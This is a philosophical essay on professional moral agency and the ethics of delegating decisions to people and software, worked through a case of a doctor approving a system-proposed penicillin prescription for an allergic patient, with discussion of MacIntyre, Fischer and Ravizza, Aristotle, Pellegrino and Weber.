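# The Moral Agency of Professionals and the Ethics of Delegating Decisions to Non-Human Agents

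## Professions, moral agency and delegation explained

Professional ethics covers doctors, lawyers, judges, engineers, officials and others whose occupations give them power over people who depend on them. Delegation has long been part of the subject, because professionals rarely do all their work themselves. Surgeons let trainees close wounds, judges let clerks draft opinions, and ministers sign letters they did not write. Software can now read a medical record, choose a drug and send the order to a pharmacy, so the delegate no longer has to be a person. This makes it harder to say what a professional hands over and what she must still answer for.

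Suppose a man comes to a clinic with a chest infection. His doctor has a system that reads his record, proposes a drug and a dose and, if the clinic allows it, sends the prescription by itself. The system proposes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and the doctor approves it. The man is allergic to penicillin, but his allergy is noted only in a scanned letter from another hospital, and the system does not read scanned letters. He takes the first capsules and ends up in intensive care. The question of who was responsible has several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings.

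### What sets a professional apart

The doctor is a professional, someone who is trained and authorised to use discretion over other people's important interests and is bound by the standards of an occupation. Discretion is the freedom to judge a case on its particulars when the rules do not settle it or should not be followed. A guideline may name amoxicillin as the first choice for chest infections, but the doctor still has to judge whether this man needs an antibiotic at all.

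Other skilled workers use discretion too. A joiner makes dozens of judgements that no plan dictates, but his customer can see whether the door shuts. Tapper and Millett's *Revisiting the concept of a profession* collects some twenty definitions, including one by the sociologist Eliot Freidson that explains the difference. On his account, a profession has privileges, such as an exclusive licence, because its work takes complex judgement and its clients cannot assess the quality of what they get. They have to trust the practitioner, which makes sense only if she puts their interests and the public's above her own and the profession polices its members. Even if the man in the clinic got better, he could not tell whether his prescription was a good one, since many chest infections clear up untreated.

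In the same collection, the medical ethicists Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma describe the person seeking help as dependent, vulnerable and exploitable. They call the professional the final common pathway through which help and harm must pass. A system that sends out prescriptions by itself creates a second pathway that bypasses the professional.

The encyclopedia article *Profession and Professional Ethics* argues that professionals have special duties. Their exclusive knowledge gives them power, and American professions face remarkably little outside oversight, so the obligations in their ethics must restrain them. The article rejects what it calls the commercial picture, on which a doctor sells treatment much as a shopkeeper sells shoes, and owes her customers only honest dealing and whatever she has agreed to provide. Some commentators likewise doubt that a licence brings any special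 duties. The article's argument is much stronger as an account of what the public may expect in return for a monopoly than as a description of how professions behave, since the article itself recounts how physicians opposed health insurance programmes in the mid-twentieth century to preserve the economic arrangements they preferred.

The article also distinguishes between kinds of expert judgement, and the distinction matters for delegation. The doctor judges what is wrong with the patient, what would probably follow from each possible treatment, and which treatment would serve him best. She can leave further judgements about how to carry out the treatment to a technician, who may be quite capable of giving an injection without being able to tell whether a patient needs one. A system that calculates a dose from body weight is doing a technician's work, whereas a system that chooses the drug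 is making one of the doctor's judgements.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and can fairly be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe consideration for its own sake. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, uses the term "moral recipient" instead, which avoids confusion with medical patients. Most adults are both moral agents and moral patients. A newborn in an incubator is only a moral patient, because the staff have duties towards her but nobody would blame her for anything she does.

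Duties to a moral patient cover thought as well as action. On the non-utilitarian view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a doctor who gives a man's interests too little weight when she decides to give him a drug wrongs him in particular, even if the drug does him no harm.

In law and computing, the word "agent" also has a weaker sense, meaning anything that acts on another's behalf. A delegate only has to be an agent in this sense, so non-human agents include organisations as well as software. The doctor could leave the choice of drug to a hospital committee or an insurer's approvals department, though philosophers disagree about whether such bodies are moral agents in the full sense.

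### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that it is fair to praise or blame a person for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces these two conditions through the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart back to Aristotle.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, say that in practice the control condition requires that the person could have chosen not to cause the outcome and was not, for instance, under duress. Control comes in degrees. A doctor with ten seconds for each order may be entitled to refuse any of them and still have little control over the orders issued in her name. The philosophers known as attributionists, whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* surveys, do not accept the control condition.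 They ask instead whether an action reflects the person's own judgements and values, and some of them would blame people for things outside their control.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be morally responsible for an action: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. In its example, John presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. His mistake seems to excuse him, but on the usual view it does not if the mistake was his own fault, say because he ignored a warning sign above the button. The doctor who approves amoxicillin without knowing about the allergy is in John's position, and the unopened letter is the equivalent of the warning sign.

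Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's knowledge must be for her to deserve blame. Some require that she foresaw an event of exactly the kind that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw that someone might come to harm. Much of the argument about machines depends on this disagreement. The doctor cannot predict the system's next error, but she can know that a system which skips scanned letters will sooner or later miss an allergy. On the less demanding view, that is enough for her to deserve blame if she relies on it unchecked. A stricter view holds that ignorance is culpable only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong at the time, such as skipping the training on the system's limits. People seldom neglect such things in full awareness, so this view excuses a great deal, which its critics count against it.

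Computers can weaken a user's knowledge even when she makes no single blameworthy choice. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), one operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages. Most did not involve patient safety, so she tended to ignore them and did not notice an overdose coming. The people who designed the messages played a large part in her lack of knowledge.

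### One wrong prescription, five kinds of responsibility

In *Responsibility*, Johnson retells Hart's story about a drunken sea captain, which shows how many things "responsible" can mean. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, meaning that he had a duty. He was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it, although he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts then held him responsible, meaning that he had to bear a penalty. Analyzing the amoxicillin case requires five such meanings.

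Causal responsibility requires the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, so software can be a cause in the same way a storm can. By that test, the harm had many causes, including the system's output, the doctor's approval, a clerk's failure to enter the allergy when scanning the letter, and the allergy itself.

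The duties that come with a role exist before anything goes wrong. A doctor's duties include checking for allergies before she prescribes, and a clinic's include keeping records that its staff can use. Porter and colleagues say an AI system can have tasks but not duties. They add that a role's demands must be achievable with the support available, so a clinic cannot require the doctor to check for allergies without giving her time to do so.

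Answerability is the duty and ability to give one's reasons for a decision to those entitled to hear them. The man may ask why his doctor gave him penicillin, and she owes him a reply whether or not she did anything wrong. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Trystan Goetze compares two people whose loan applications have failed. One dealt with a human adviser and can ask for reasons and, if they seem poor, take the matter to a supervisor. The other dealt with a computer, may get no reasons, and cannot make it consider a fact it has no way of taking in.

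Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong or harmful act, and it depends on the conditions of control and knowledge. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often follows culpability but can exist without it. As Johnson points out, the law can make a company pay for a defective product even if the company did everything possible to make it safe. The law can also make an employer pay for a wrong committed by an employee.

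Small changes to the facts of the case pull these kinds of responsibility apart:

| What happened | Did the doctor help cause harm? | Did she breach a duty? | Is she culpable? | Who may have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter was in the record and she approved the order without opening it | Yes | Yes | Yes | The doctor, or the clinic that employs her |
| Nobody knew of the allergy, including the patient | Yes | No | No | Probably nobody |
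| An update had switched off the system's allergy check and the maker had told no one | Yes | Arguably | Slightly, if at all | The maker, and perhaps the clinic or the doctor |
| She read the letter and ignored it, but the pharmacist stopped the order | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody, since no harm followed |

She owes the patient an explanation in every row of the table, because answerability is the only kind of responsibility that does not depend on the outcome or on who was at fault.

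### Using a tool, taking advice, deferring and delegating

A doctor who works out a dose on a calculator is using a tool, because she has already decided what to calculate and what to do with the result. When she takes advice, an adviser proposes an answer to the question she has to settle, and she weighs it against her own view. She defers when she adopts the answer without weighing it, because she trusts its source. Deference can be sensible, and doctors defer to radiologists every day. In all these cases she still writes the prescription herself. Delegation means giving another agent a task and the authority to make at least some of the choices in it, and the delegator may never look at the individual case.

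Advice can turn into deference without anyone choosing it. Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023), in *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*, describe how this happens with systems such as one that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. The system is arguably the best support available, so the doctor has a moral reason to follow it and needs solid independent grounds to depart from it. She often cannot get them at the bedside, because she has to act quickly and cannot see how the system works. Overriding it would then be a risk she could not justify, so she follows it. Pozzi and van den Hoven support this account with argument rather than measurements, and how well it applies depends on the setting. The doctor with the chest-infection patient, for example, could have checked the advice independently by asking him about allergies.

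How much a person delegates depends partly on how she words the request. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation to software as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and points out that vague instructions give an AI agent more discretion over how to do it. A doctor who tells an agent to send a named drug at a named dose has chosen the treatment herself, but if she tells it only to treat the infection, she has delegated the choice of drug, perhaps without noticing.

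Writers on delegation talk past one another about whether responsibility transfers along with authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, says that delegation involves a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, whether the delegate is a human or an AI. Porter and colleagues regard any talk of transferring moral responsibility to an AI system as illegitimate, and warn that companies could use it to escape their own responsibility. The two positions are closer than they sound if the first is about assigning tasks and the second about deserving blame, but using the word "responsibility" for both obscures the difference.

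### Four degrees of handing over

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for controlling undersea vehicles from a distance. For professional decisions four degrees are enough:

1. **The machine advises.** The system recommends amoxicillin, and the doctor writes that prescription or a different one.
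2. **The machine drafts for approval.** The system fills in a complete order, which goes nowhere until she signs it.
3. **The machine acts unless stopped.** The order goes to the pharmacy after an hour, say, unless she cancels it.
4. **The machine acts alone.** The order goes out at once. She may have set limits beforehand, and she may read the log afterwards.

If the doctor does nothing, the man gets no prescription under the first two degrees, but he gets one under the last two. The step from the second degree to the third is therefore larger than it looks, particularly where mistakes are hard to undo. The doctor can cancel a prescription only until the patient swallows the drug. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter safeguards for irreversible actions, and contrast drafting an email with sending it.

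At the lower degrees of delegation, people can also hand over more than it seems. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep the final approval.

The degrees describe decisions rather than products, since one system might advise on antibiotics but renew blood-pressure tablets on its own. In this they differ from the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which describe the user as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the "approver" level, the agent turns to the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs her consent for a consequential action, so it drafts for approval in some cases and acts alone in the rest.

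In early 2026, 81 per cent of surveyed American physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38 per cent in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care. Such summaries inform a decision without taking it over. In state-approved pilots in Utah, software issues prescriptions itself, but the survey did not measure how many decisions doctors have handed to AI.

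## What makes a professional's decision a moral act

When a doctor lets a system choose a drug, she hands over arithmetic and pharmacology. She may also hand over something that only a person can answer for, depending on what she was doing when she chose drugs herself. Philosophers have looked for the moral part of a decision in the person's understanding of her role, her ability to respond to reasons, and her character. They judge the doctor who approved amoxicillin for a man with a penicillin allergy differently.

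### The man who scheduled the trains

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1999), in *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency*, tells the story of J, who had learned at school that good people carry out the duties of their roles and keep out of what does not concern them. J made his career on the railways, where he scheduled trains, monitored the drivers and dealt with breakdowns. Early on he was mildly curious about whether his trains carried commuters or cattle, but his superiors told him firmly to stick to his job, and he fell into the habit of not noticing. He kept the habit when the freight was munitions and the passengers were Jews on their way to extermination camps. When questioned later, he replied that he had not known, that it was not for someone in his position to know, and that he had done his duty.

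Some commentators insist that J must have known. MacIntyre assumes that he is sincere and asks whether he is guilty anyway.

He starts from the widely shared view that moral agents answer for what they intend, for incidental aspects of their actions that they should have been aware of, and for at least some of the effects they could reasonably have predicted. The doctor intended only to treat an infection. But she was also giving penicillin to an allergic man, which she should have been aware of because the letter was in his record. A severe reaction was a predictable effect.

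A role can narrow this list. An examiner may know that the candidate with the highest marks is also the most arrogant, and that winning the prize will make him worse, but the examiner's job is to ignore that. A clerk in a lost property office who returns a handgun to an owner he knows to be dangerously paranoid is also doing his job, but MacIntyre still holds him responsible. The doctor routinely meets both kinds of fact. She ought to disregard her patient's rudeness when she chooses his treatment, but she ought to take his letter into account. MacIntyre offers no formula for telling such cases apart, but he says that moral agents must be able to do it in practice, and to give their reasons, by the best standards available to them.

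J had learned that the standards of his role were the best ones, and everyone who held him to account agreed. Anyone who condemns him therefore also holds him responsible for failing to question what nobody around him questioned. MacIntyre accepts this, and holds that moral agents are responsible for the standards they reason by as well as for their actions. Suppose the clinic has always taught its doctors that the records staff handle scanned letters, and none of the doctors ever opens one. The doctor then did what any of her colleagues would have done, but she would still have to explain why she thought the clinic's practice was good enough.

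According to MacIntyre, the doctor has to understand herself in three ways to question a standard. First, she has to see herself as having a character that she brings to her job but that is not defined by it alone. Second, she needs justified confidence in her own judgement when she thinks her role demands the wrong thing, and she can get it only by regularly testing her reasoning with critics she trusts, such as colleagues, family and friends. Third, she has to see herself as accountable as a rational individual, not just as someone who holds a post. She owes an account both to the people she has argued things through with and to those who still rely on the standards she rejects. In a clinic, a weekly meeting where a junior can ask why nobody opens the letters would help with all three.

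Even if moral agency needs such places, MacIntyre does not think a society without them excuses its members. He had helped in a small way with a 1970s study of the American electric power industry. Executives gave somewhat different answers to much the same questions depending on whether they spoke as executives, parents or concerned citizens, and they seemed unaware of it. As executives, they could not even consider a cut in total power consumption as a serious policy. MacIntyre calls this compartmentalisation, and he denies that living this way gravely diminishes responsibility. He argues that practical reasoning tends to extend beyond a role, so confining it there takes self-discipline, and nobody can develop the habit without cooperating in it. J cooperated more than most, since he defended his way of life with pride.

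This last step is the weakest in the argument. J trained himself out of his earlier curiosity, so it is fair to say his ignorance was partly his own doing. A young doctor who joins a clinic where nobody reads scanned letters needs no self-discipline to leave them unread too, because she may never have had a question to suppress. MacIntyre's conclusion fits people who noticed something and stopped asking about it much better than people who never thought to ask.

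### Responding to reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) set a less demanding standard for moral agency, one that does not require an agent to be a critic of her society. They argue that she has enough control to be responsible for an action if it comes from a process of her own that can respond to reasons. They call this guidance control. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) contrasts it with regulative control, the power to have chosen and done otherwise, which he thinks responsibility does not require.

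Thought experiments give this some support. Imagine a hidden device that would have made the doctor choose amoxicillin if she had started to lean towards anything else. She never does, so the device stays idle and she chooses amoxicillin for her own reasons. She could not have chosen otherwise, yet it would be odd to excuse her because of a device that did nothing.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions precisely. The "mechanism" is whatever process actually produced the action, such as deliberation or habit. It has to be the agent's own, and it has to pass two tests:

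1. It is regularly receptive to reasons. There are possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism is at work, there is sufficient reason to act differently, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
2. It is at least weakly reactive to reasons. In at least one such situation, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it.

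Someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 would presumably see a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it. If she would not also see $6 million as a sufficient reason, the pattern of reasons she recognises makes no sense, and it is doubtful that she is responsible for the purchase. The second test requires only one situation because Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Many commentators have criticised that claim, and Fischer later argued that the theory could hold without it.

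A mechanism becomes the agent's own when she takes responsibility for it. Fischer says this happens gradually through moral education, as a person comes to believe that her choices affect the world and that she is a fair target for other people's moral reactions to them. He and MacIntyre are closer than they first appear, since both require the agent to see herself in a certain way, though MacIntyre requires much more.

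The doctor was clearly responsive to reasons if she was thinking about her patient. If he had mentioned, as she was about to sign, that penicillin once made his face swell, she would have picked another drug. She had control but didn't know about the reaction. But suppose this was her hundredth order of the day and she was pressing "approve" without reading. A habit then produced the approval, and if that habit would have let any order through, it was not responsive to reasons at all. On this theory, she did not control that approval in the relevant sense. Any blame must be for something earlier, either her letting herself start working that way or the clinic giving her a hundred orders to get through. The verdict depends heavily on whether one describes the mechanism as her medical judgement or as her habit of clicking, and both descriptions are natural.

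Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem. They imagine a man called Tony who can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but who inexplicably cannot see this about one particular person. He slaps that person to amuse a friend. Tony passes both tests because he recognises reasons regularly enough elsewhere, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not have recognised. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that this pattern of recognition is not understandable, but then they would also have to excuse Tony for slapping anyone else, although he knows he should not. The example is contrived, but the objection also applies to a much more familiar kind of person, someone who cannot recognise a whole type of reason. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must also require the agent to be able to recognise the actual reason against what she is doing.

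J could be such a person. He responded well to reasons about timetables and drivers, but not at all to reasons about what was in the wagons. If he could not recognise those reasons, the objection supports excusing him, whereas he seems to pass the original tests. Whether to excuse him then depends largely on how he became blind to them. Tony's blindness just happened to him, while J's grew out of an instruction he chose to follow. The young doctor in the clinic, by contrast, knows that an allergy is a reason not to give penicillin, and would see at once why the letters mattered if someone asked her what might be in them.

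### Practical wisdom

A doctor can respond to reasons and still decide badly. Virtue ethics, which starts from good character, offers a fuller account of deciding well. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, its main ancient source, describes practical wisdom as a capacity to act, with true reasoning, in matters of human good. This takes more than general knowledge. Telling someone to take whatever the medical art prescribes doesn't help him know which medicine to take. A person who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, is less likely to produce health than one who knows only that chicken is wholesome. Knowledge of particulars comes from experience, which is why Aristotle thinks young people can be mathematicians but can't have practical wisdom.

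He also observes that a person can be wrong about the general rule or about the particular case. The doctor knew that penicillin is dangerous to people who are allergic to it, but she was wrong about whether the man was allergic.

Aristotle says that in a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident, but that in practical wisdom the reverse is true. A potter who deliberately spoils a pot may still be an excellent potter. A doctor who knowingly gives penicillin to an allergic patient may also know pharmacology very well, but she has acted far worse than a doctor who missed the allergy. Prescribing is therefore not only a craft, since by the standard of craft alone she would be the better doctor.

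Aristotle sometimes treats medicine as a craft that produces health and sometimes uses it to illustrate practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek). *A Critical Interpretive Literature Review of Phronesis in Medicine* reports that scholars still disagree about whether medicine is a craft or practical wisdom.

Pellegrino (2005) argues in *The "Telos" of Medicine and the Good of the Patient* that a clinical decision must be both technically right and morally good. Klein (2006), in *Clinical Experts as Moral Agents*, explains an earlier essay in which Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions, much as the encyclopedia article on professional ethics does: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. The answer to the third question depends on what the patient values. One patient will accept a risky operation in the hope of living to see a grandchild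 born, while another will prefer fewer but more comfortable days at home.

Even a routine choice of antibiotic raises the question of what should be done. The man with the chest infection might prefer to wait two days to see if it clears up rather than risk a drug's side effects. A doctor who reads "amoxicillin" on a screen and approves it has accepted an answer about what can be done, perhaps without ever asking what should be done.

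Pellegrino ranks four levels of a patient's good. The lowest is the medical good, the relief of illness and pain. Above it he puts the patient's own view of his good, then his good as a human being with dignity, and at the top his spiritual good. A lower good must give way when it conflicts with a higher one, so a blood transfusion does not heal a Jehovah's Witness who rejects it, even if it works medically. He applies the same scheme to other professions. A lawyer must know court procedure, but also whether her client wants to settle, and one client may give up part of a claim out of charity towards his opponent. To serve all four levels, a professional needs prudence, or practical wisdom. According to *Towards an Empirically Informed Account of Phronesis in Medicine* (2016), Pellegrino and Thomasma thought prudence indispensable because it coordinates a doctor's other virtues.

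The scheme rests on the contested idea that medicine has an end by its nature, which people discover rather than choose. Pellegrino recounts that an international project run by the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, favored settling the goals of medicine through public dialogue and negotiation, and that all but one of the contributors rejected the classical notion of ends. Pellegrino also held that the purpose of medicine shapes even the scientific steps of diagnosis, but Klein questions how it could shape the calculation of probabilities. Klein's doubt seems right about the probabilities themselves, since the chance that the man has pneumonia is the same whatever he wants from life. But his wishes do affect how sure the doctor has to be before she treats him and which tests are worth putting him through, so values enter when she moves from calculating to acting.

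The ranking is also of limited help when a patient's good competes with that of strangers. Every course of antibiotics gives resistant bacteria a chance to spread, so a doctor who refuses one to a patient who would benefit slightly is protecting other people.

Oakley and Cocking (2001), in *Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles*, consider whether a role deserves a virtuous person's loyalty. Their chapter *A virtue ethics approach to professional roles* (2001) ties good conduct in a role to the profession's goals. A good profession is committed to a key human good, such as health, that plays a crucial part in a flourishing life, and each role within the profession has to contribute to that goal. J's post contributed to running a railway, which is ordinarily useful, but by the end the post served mass murder, and even excellent scheduling could not make it a good role.

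In *A practical philosophy for doctors?*, the psychiatrist Sidney Bloch (2003) reviews the book and highlights its idea of a "regulative ideal", a standard of excellence that a person has absorbed so thoroughly that she adjusts her motives and conduct to it, or at least keeps them from conflicting with it. An unopened letter bothers a doctor with such an ideal without her having to recite a duty to check for allergies. Bloch doubts that good character is a sufficient basis for practice, and wonders whether it can settle dilemmas such as involuntary hospitalisation or the allocation of resources. Even in the simpler case of the letter, virtue ethics is better at explaining why it was wrong not to look than at explaining how many minutes the doctor owes to each patient's old correspondence when the waiting room is full.

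Some virtue ethicists have therefore turned to working conditions. In *Developing a better targeted virtue ethics approach to medical regulation*, Oakley (2025) notes that recent writers on medical policy stress the importance of workplaces where doctors can develop the awareness that practical wisdom needs. He argues that virtue ethics can also judge policies more directly.

### Can a role permit what would otherwise be wrong?

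Oakley and Cocking observe that people praise professionals for traits they would consider vices in ordinary life. A barrister who makes a truthful witness look unreliable may be serving her client well, but someone who did the same to a neighbour would be a bully. Role morality is the idea that a role can change what its holder may or must do.

The modern debate is largely about lawyers. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom pointed out that a professional role allows people to set aside considerations that would matter to anyone else, and he worried that lawyers come to live in a simplified moral world where little counts except the client. David Luban asked for a chain of justification in which the act serves a duty of the role, the duty is necessary to the role, the role is necessary to the institution, and the institution is worth having. An institution that is only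 moderately good cannot justify very bad acts. Arthur Applbaum was more sceptical. He considered Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who put people to death for the king and then for the revolutionaries. Sanson could plead the same professional duty each time, but Applbaum argued that giving an act a professional name does not remove the wrong done to its victim.

Luban's chain helps with the problem that MacIntyre left to practical judgement. Prizes for the best work would be pointless if examiners marked down arrogant candidates, so examiners serve the purpose of the prize by ignoring character. A lost property office, however, can serve its purpose without its clerk handing a weapon to a dangerous man.

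The doctor's case is less clear than either. A clinic can see more patients if its doctors rely on the main record and leave the letters to others, which is a real good. If a clerk read every letter and entered every allergy, the doctor would be entitled not to look. The problem was that she left the letters to others when nobody else was reading them. A role can much more easily excuse a professional from considering something when another person has taken on that task, and the professional needs some reason to believe that someone has.

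### Officials and their discretion

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of officials who set aside their own opinions. Weber's ideal civil servants may protest an order, but if their superior insists, they carry it out "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on this account for its proposals on AI in public offices.

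The democratic case for this is that citizens elect legislators, not clerks, and can trust an office to apply the law only if its staff do not replace it with rules of their own. Schmitz and Bryson, following the political scientists Hood and Lodge, describe the arrangement as a bargain in which officials give up some discretion in return for security and diffused responsibility. Officials who comply with the rules carry little or no blame for what they do in office.

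J's defence sounds like an appeal to that bargain. But as Schmitz and Bryson present it, the bargain includes transparent accountability to a legitimate authority at the top, which in a democracy means elected representatives. If an official does not carry the blame for a decision, someone else must be able to answer for it. J worked for a regime that murdered its passengers, so his obedience could not transfer his responsibility to anyone with the right to take it.

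Officials also cannot fully meet Weber's ideal, because no set of instructions can cover every case. Schmitz and Bryson cite Michael Lipsky, whose work on "street-level" officials such as police officers and welfare workers made this point famous. These officials have to interpret vague laws, reconcile conflicting orders and make many small decisions on the spot, so even those who claim only to apply the rules have usually decided what the rules mean.

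On Schmitz and Bryson's reading, Bernardo Zacka holds that public offices work well partly because officials differ in their moral dispositions. A strict official and an indulgent one, for example, extend and correct each other's judgements over time. These differences also make it more likely that somebody will question an instruction or blow the whistle. In the clinic, one meticulous doctor who reads everything might have found out years ago that the letters contained information about allergies.

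Lipsky's and Zacka's arguments have different implications for automation. If officials need discretion only because nobody can write enough rules, a more capable information system could reduce that need. If discretion is valuable because it provides many different judges, replacing them all with one system makes matters worse, because it skips the same letters for every patient. Schmitz and Bryson draw this contrast, but they do not dwell on a drawback of variety. Two people with identical claims may get different answers because they queued at different desks, and preventing that is one of the best reasons for having Weber's impersonal rules.

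### What remains when a professional follows a protocol

A good deal of professional work now consists of following protocols, but a doctor who gives the recommended drug at the recommended dose still makes decisions of her own, even if she may feel that the people who wrote the guideline made them for her. She judges that the patient has the condition the guideline covers and that nothing about him makes him an exception. A warning in a protocol against using the drug in patients with penicillin allergy would not have saved the man in the clinic, because someone had to find out that he was allergic.

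Protocols also fail in ways that their writers did not foresee. In *Book 5* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes equity as a virtue that corrects the law where its generality leads to error. The equitable person supplies what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present. The chapter, titled *Of equity* in one translation, attributes the problem to the subject matter, because nobody can speak correctly about some things in general terms. Suppose a guideline recommends three doses a day and the patient lives alone with dementia. A doctor who chooses a suitable drug that the patient can take once a day, when a neighbour visits, departs from the guideline's wording but does what its writers would have wanted. *Discovering clinical phronesis* describes practical wisdom in medicine as this ability to balance general rules against the particulars of a case, which includes judging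 what would count as a good outcome.

Equity corrects a rule where the rule is defective, which implies that the rule holds in other cases and that instinct alone doesn't justify departing from it. MacIntyre lists common errors of moral judgement, such as going beyond the evidence or letting a liking or dislike for someone sway the decision, and a protocol protects patients from these errors. A tired doctor who distrusts her hunch and follows the guideline may be judging well. She keeps her moral agency as long as she has some reason to rely on the guideline and would notice if that reason no longer held.

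Even a job that seems purely mechanical leaves the worker some choices. MacIntyre gives the example of a ticket-seller, since replaced by a machine, who had to choose whether to work cheerfully or sullenly, carelessly or conscientiously, and could ask whether to go on working that way at all. Customers would have little reason to miss the cheerfulness if tickets were cheaper. Such choices matter more in a clinic, where a doctor who reads out a protocol's questions with some interest in the replies may hear about an allergy that a bored colleague would miss.

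How much moral agency a professional keeps depends on what she can still do. If the software locks the order and she cannot change it, she can only warn the patient, complain or resign. If she has only ten seconds for each order, she has little real chance to use her right to refuse. Courts have had to ask whether an act involving so little judgment counts as a decision, as in the Australian case of Pintarich. Years of such work may also erode the skill she needs to depart from the protocol when it matters.

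### Where the accounts agree and where they part

Most of these writers would look for the same four things in the doctor's decision. She should attend to her patient, act for reasons that bear on his good, be free to depart from the rule when it does not fit him, and be ready to answer for the result to people entitled to ask. By this measure her approval of the amoxicillin was a moral act, though a poor one. She had a reason for it, could have refused, and can account for it now, but she failed to attend to the patient.

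These writers agree least about freedom. Fischer thinks the doctor need not have been able to choose another drug, as long as her way of choosing was responsive to reasons. Weber's official is free to protest but not to disobey, whereas MacIntyre thinks a person who could never act against her role would be a diminished agent.

Aristotle and Weber also disagree about whether a good result needs a good motive. Aristotle notes that a person can arrive at the right action by false reasoning, and he refuses to call that good deliberation. He would give no credit to a doctor who avoided penicillin only because she had misread another patient's chart, though her own patient would be just as safe. An office on Weber's model needs correct decisions and a record of who made them, but its officials need not believe in what they are doing.

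There is also no agreement about who sets the standards. Pellegrino finds them in the nature of healing, Weber's official receives them from the legislature, and MacIntyre thinks people must work them out by arguing with one another. This affects what the doctor can say to the man in intensive care. If the clinic's rules are the proper standard, and they told her to leave the letters alone, she can explain what happened without admitting fault. MacIntyre and Pellegrino would both expect her to say whether the rules were any good.

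## What delegation between people transfers and what it leaves behind

Suppose the doctor had no software and left the man with the chest infection to a trainee instead. The trainee examines the patient and prescribes amoxicillin without opening the scanned letter, and the man still ends up in intensive care. Hospitals, courts and professional bodies have long dealt with cases like this, and their answers give a baseline for judging what changes when the delegate is a machine.

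### Four parts of a delegated decision

A delegated decision involves a task, the authority to choose, the duty to do the work well and the duty to answer for it, and a person can transfer some of these without the others.

When a senior doctor delegates a case to a trainee, the task transfers completely, since the senior does not examine the patient if the trainee does. The authority to choose transfers only provisionally. The trainee may pick the drug, but the senior can limit her options beforehand and, if the senior learns of her choice in time, overrule her or take the case back.

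The duty to do the work well is different, because the trainee takes it on and the senior keeps it. The trainee must take a proper history and read the record. The senior still owes the man competent care, but she must meet that duty differently because she now provides the care through someone else. The duty to answer also falls on both. The man is entitled to hear from the trainee why she chose amoxicillin and from the senior why she thought the trainee was ready to see him alone, since neither can give the other's explanation.

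Delegating a decision usually creates a second set of duties and changes the original ones. Writers who say that delegation transfers responsibility therefore leave this out, even when they mean only duties.

Blame doubles too, because one person's failing doesn't lessen the other's. If the senior left a new trainee alone with forty patients, and the trainee didn't bother to open the letter, each deserves blame for her own failing. Compensation is different, because the man should receive it only once, and the law has to decide who pays.

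### Choosing, instructing and supervising

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects a doctor who delegates care to be confident that the other person has the knowledge and skills for it. She also has to pass on what that person needs to know and make sure someone supervises the work. The Council holds her accountable for the decision to delegate and for the steps she took to keep the patient safe, but not for what her delegate then does.

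Instruction is an important part of delegation. A senior doctor who tells a trainee to "see to the man in room four" delegates far more than one who says "take his history and come back to me before you prescribe". If the senior knows that allergies are sometimes recorded only in scanned letters, she has to tell a trainee on her first day, who has no other way of finding out.

A supervisor has to check enough of a trainee's work to know whether trust is justified, but not so much that delegating saves no time. Most supervisors watch newcomers closely and check less as they build a good record. This is reasonable with people, because a trainee who has taken thirty careful histories will probably take the next one carefully, and one who nearly kills a patient by missing an allergy is unlikely to repeat the mistake.

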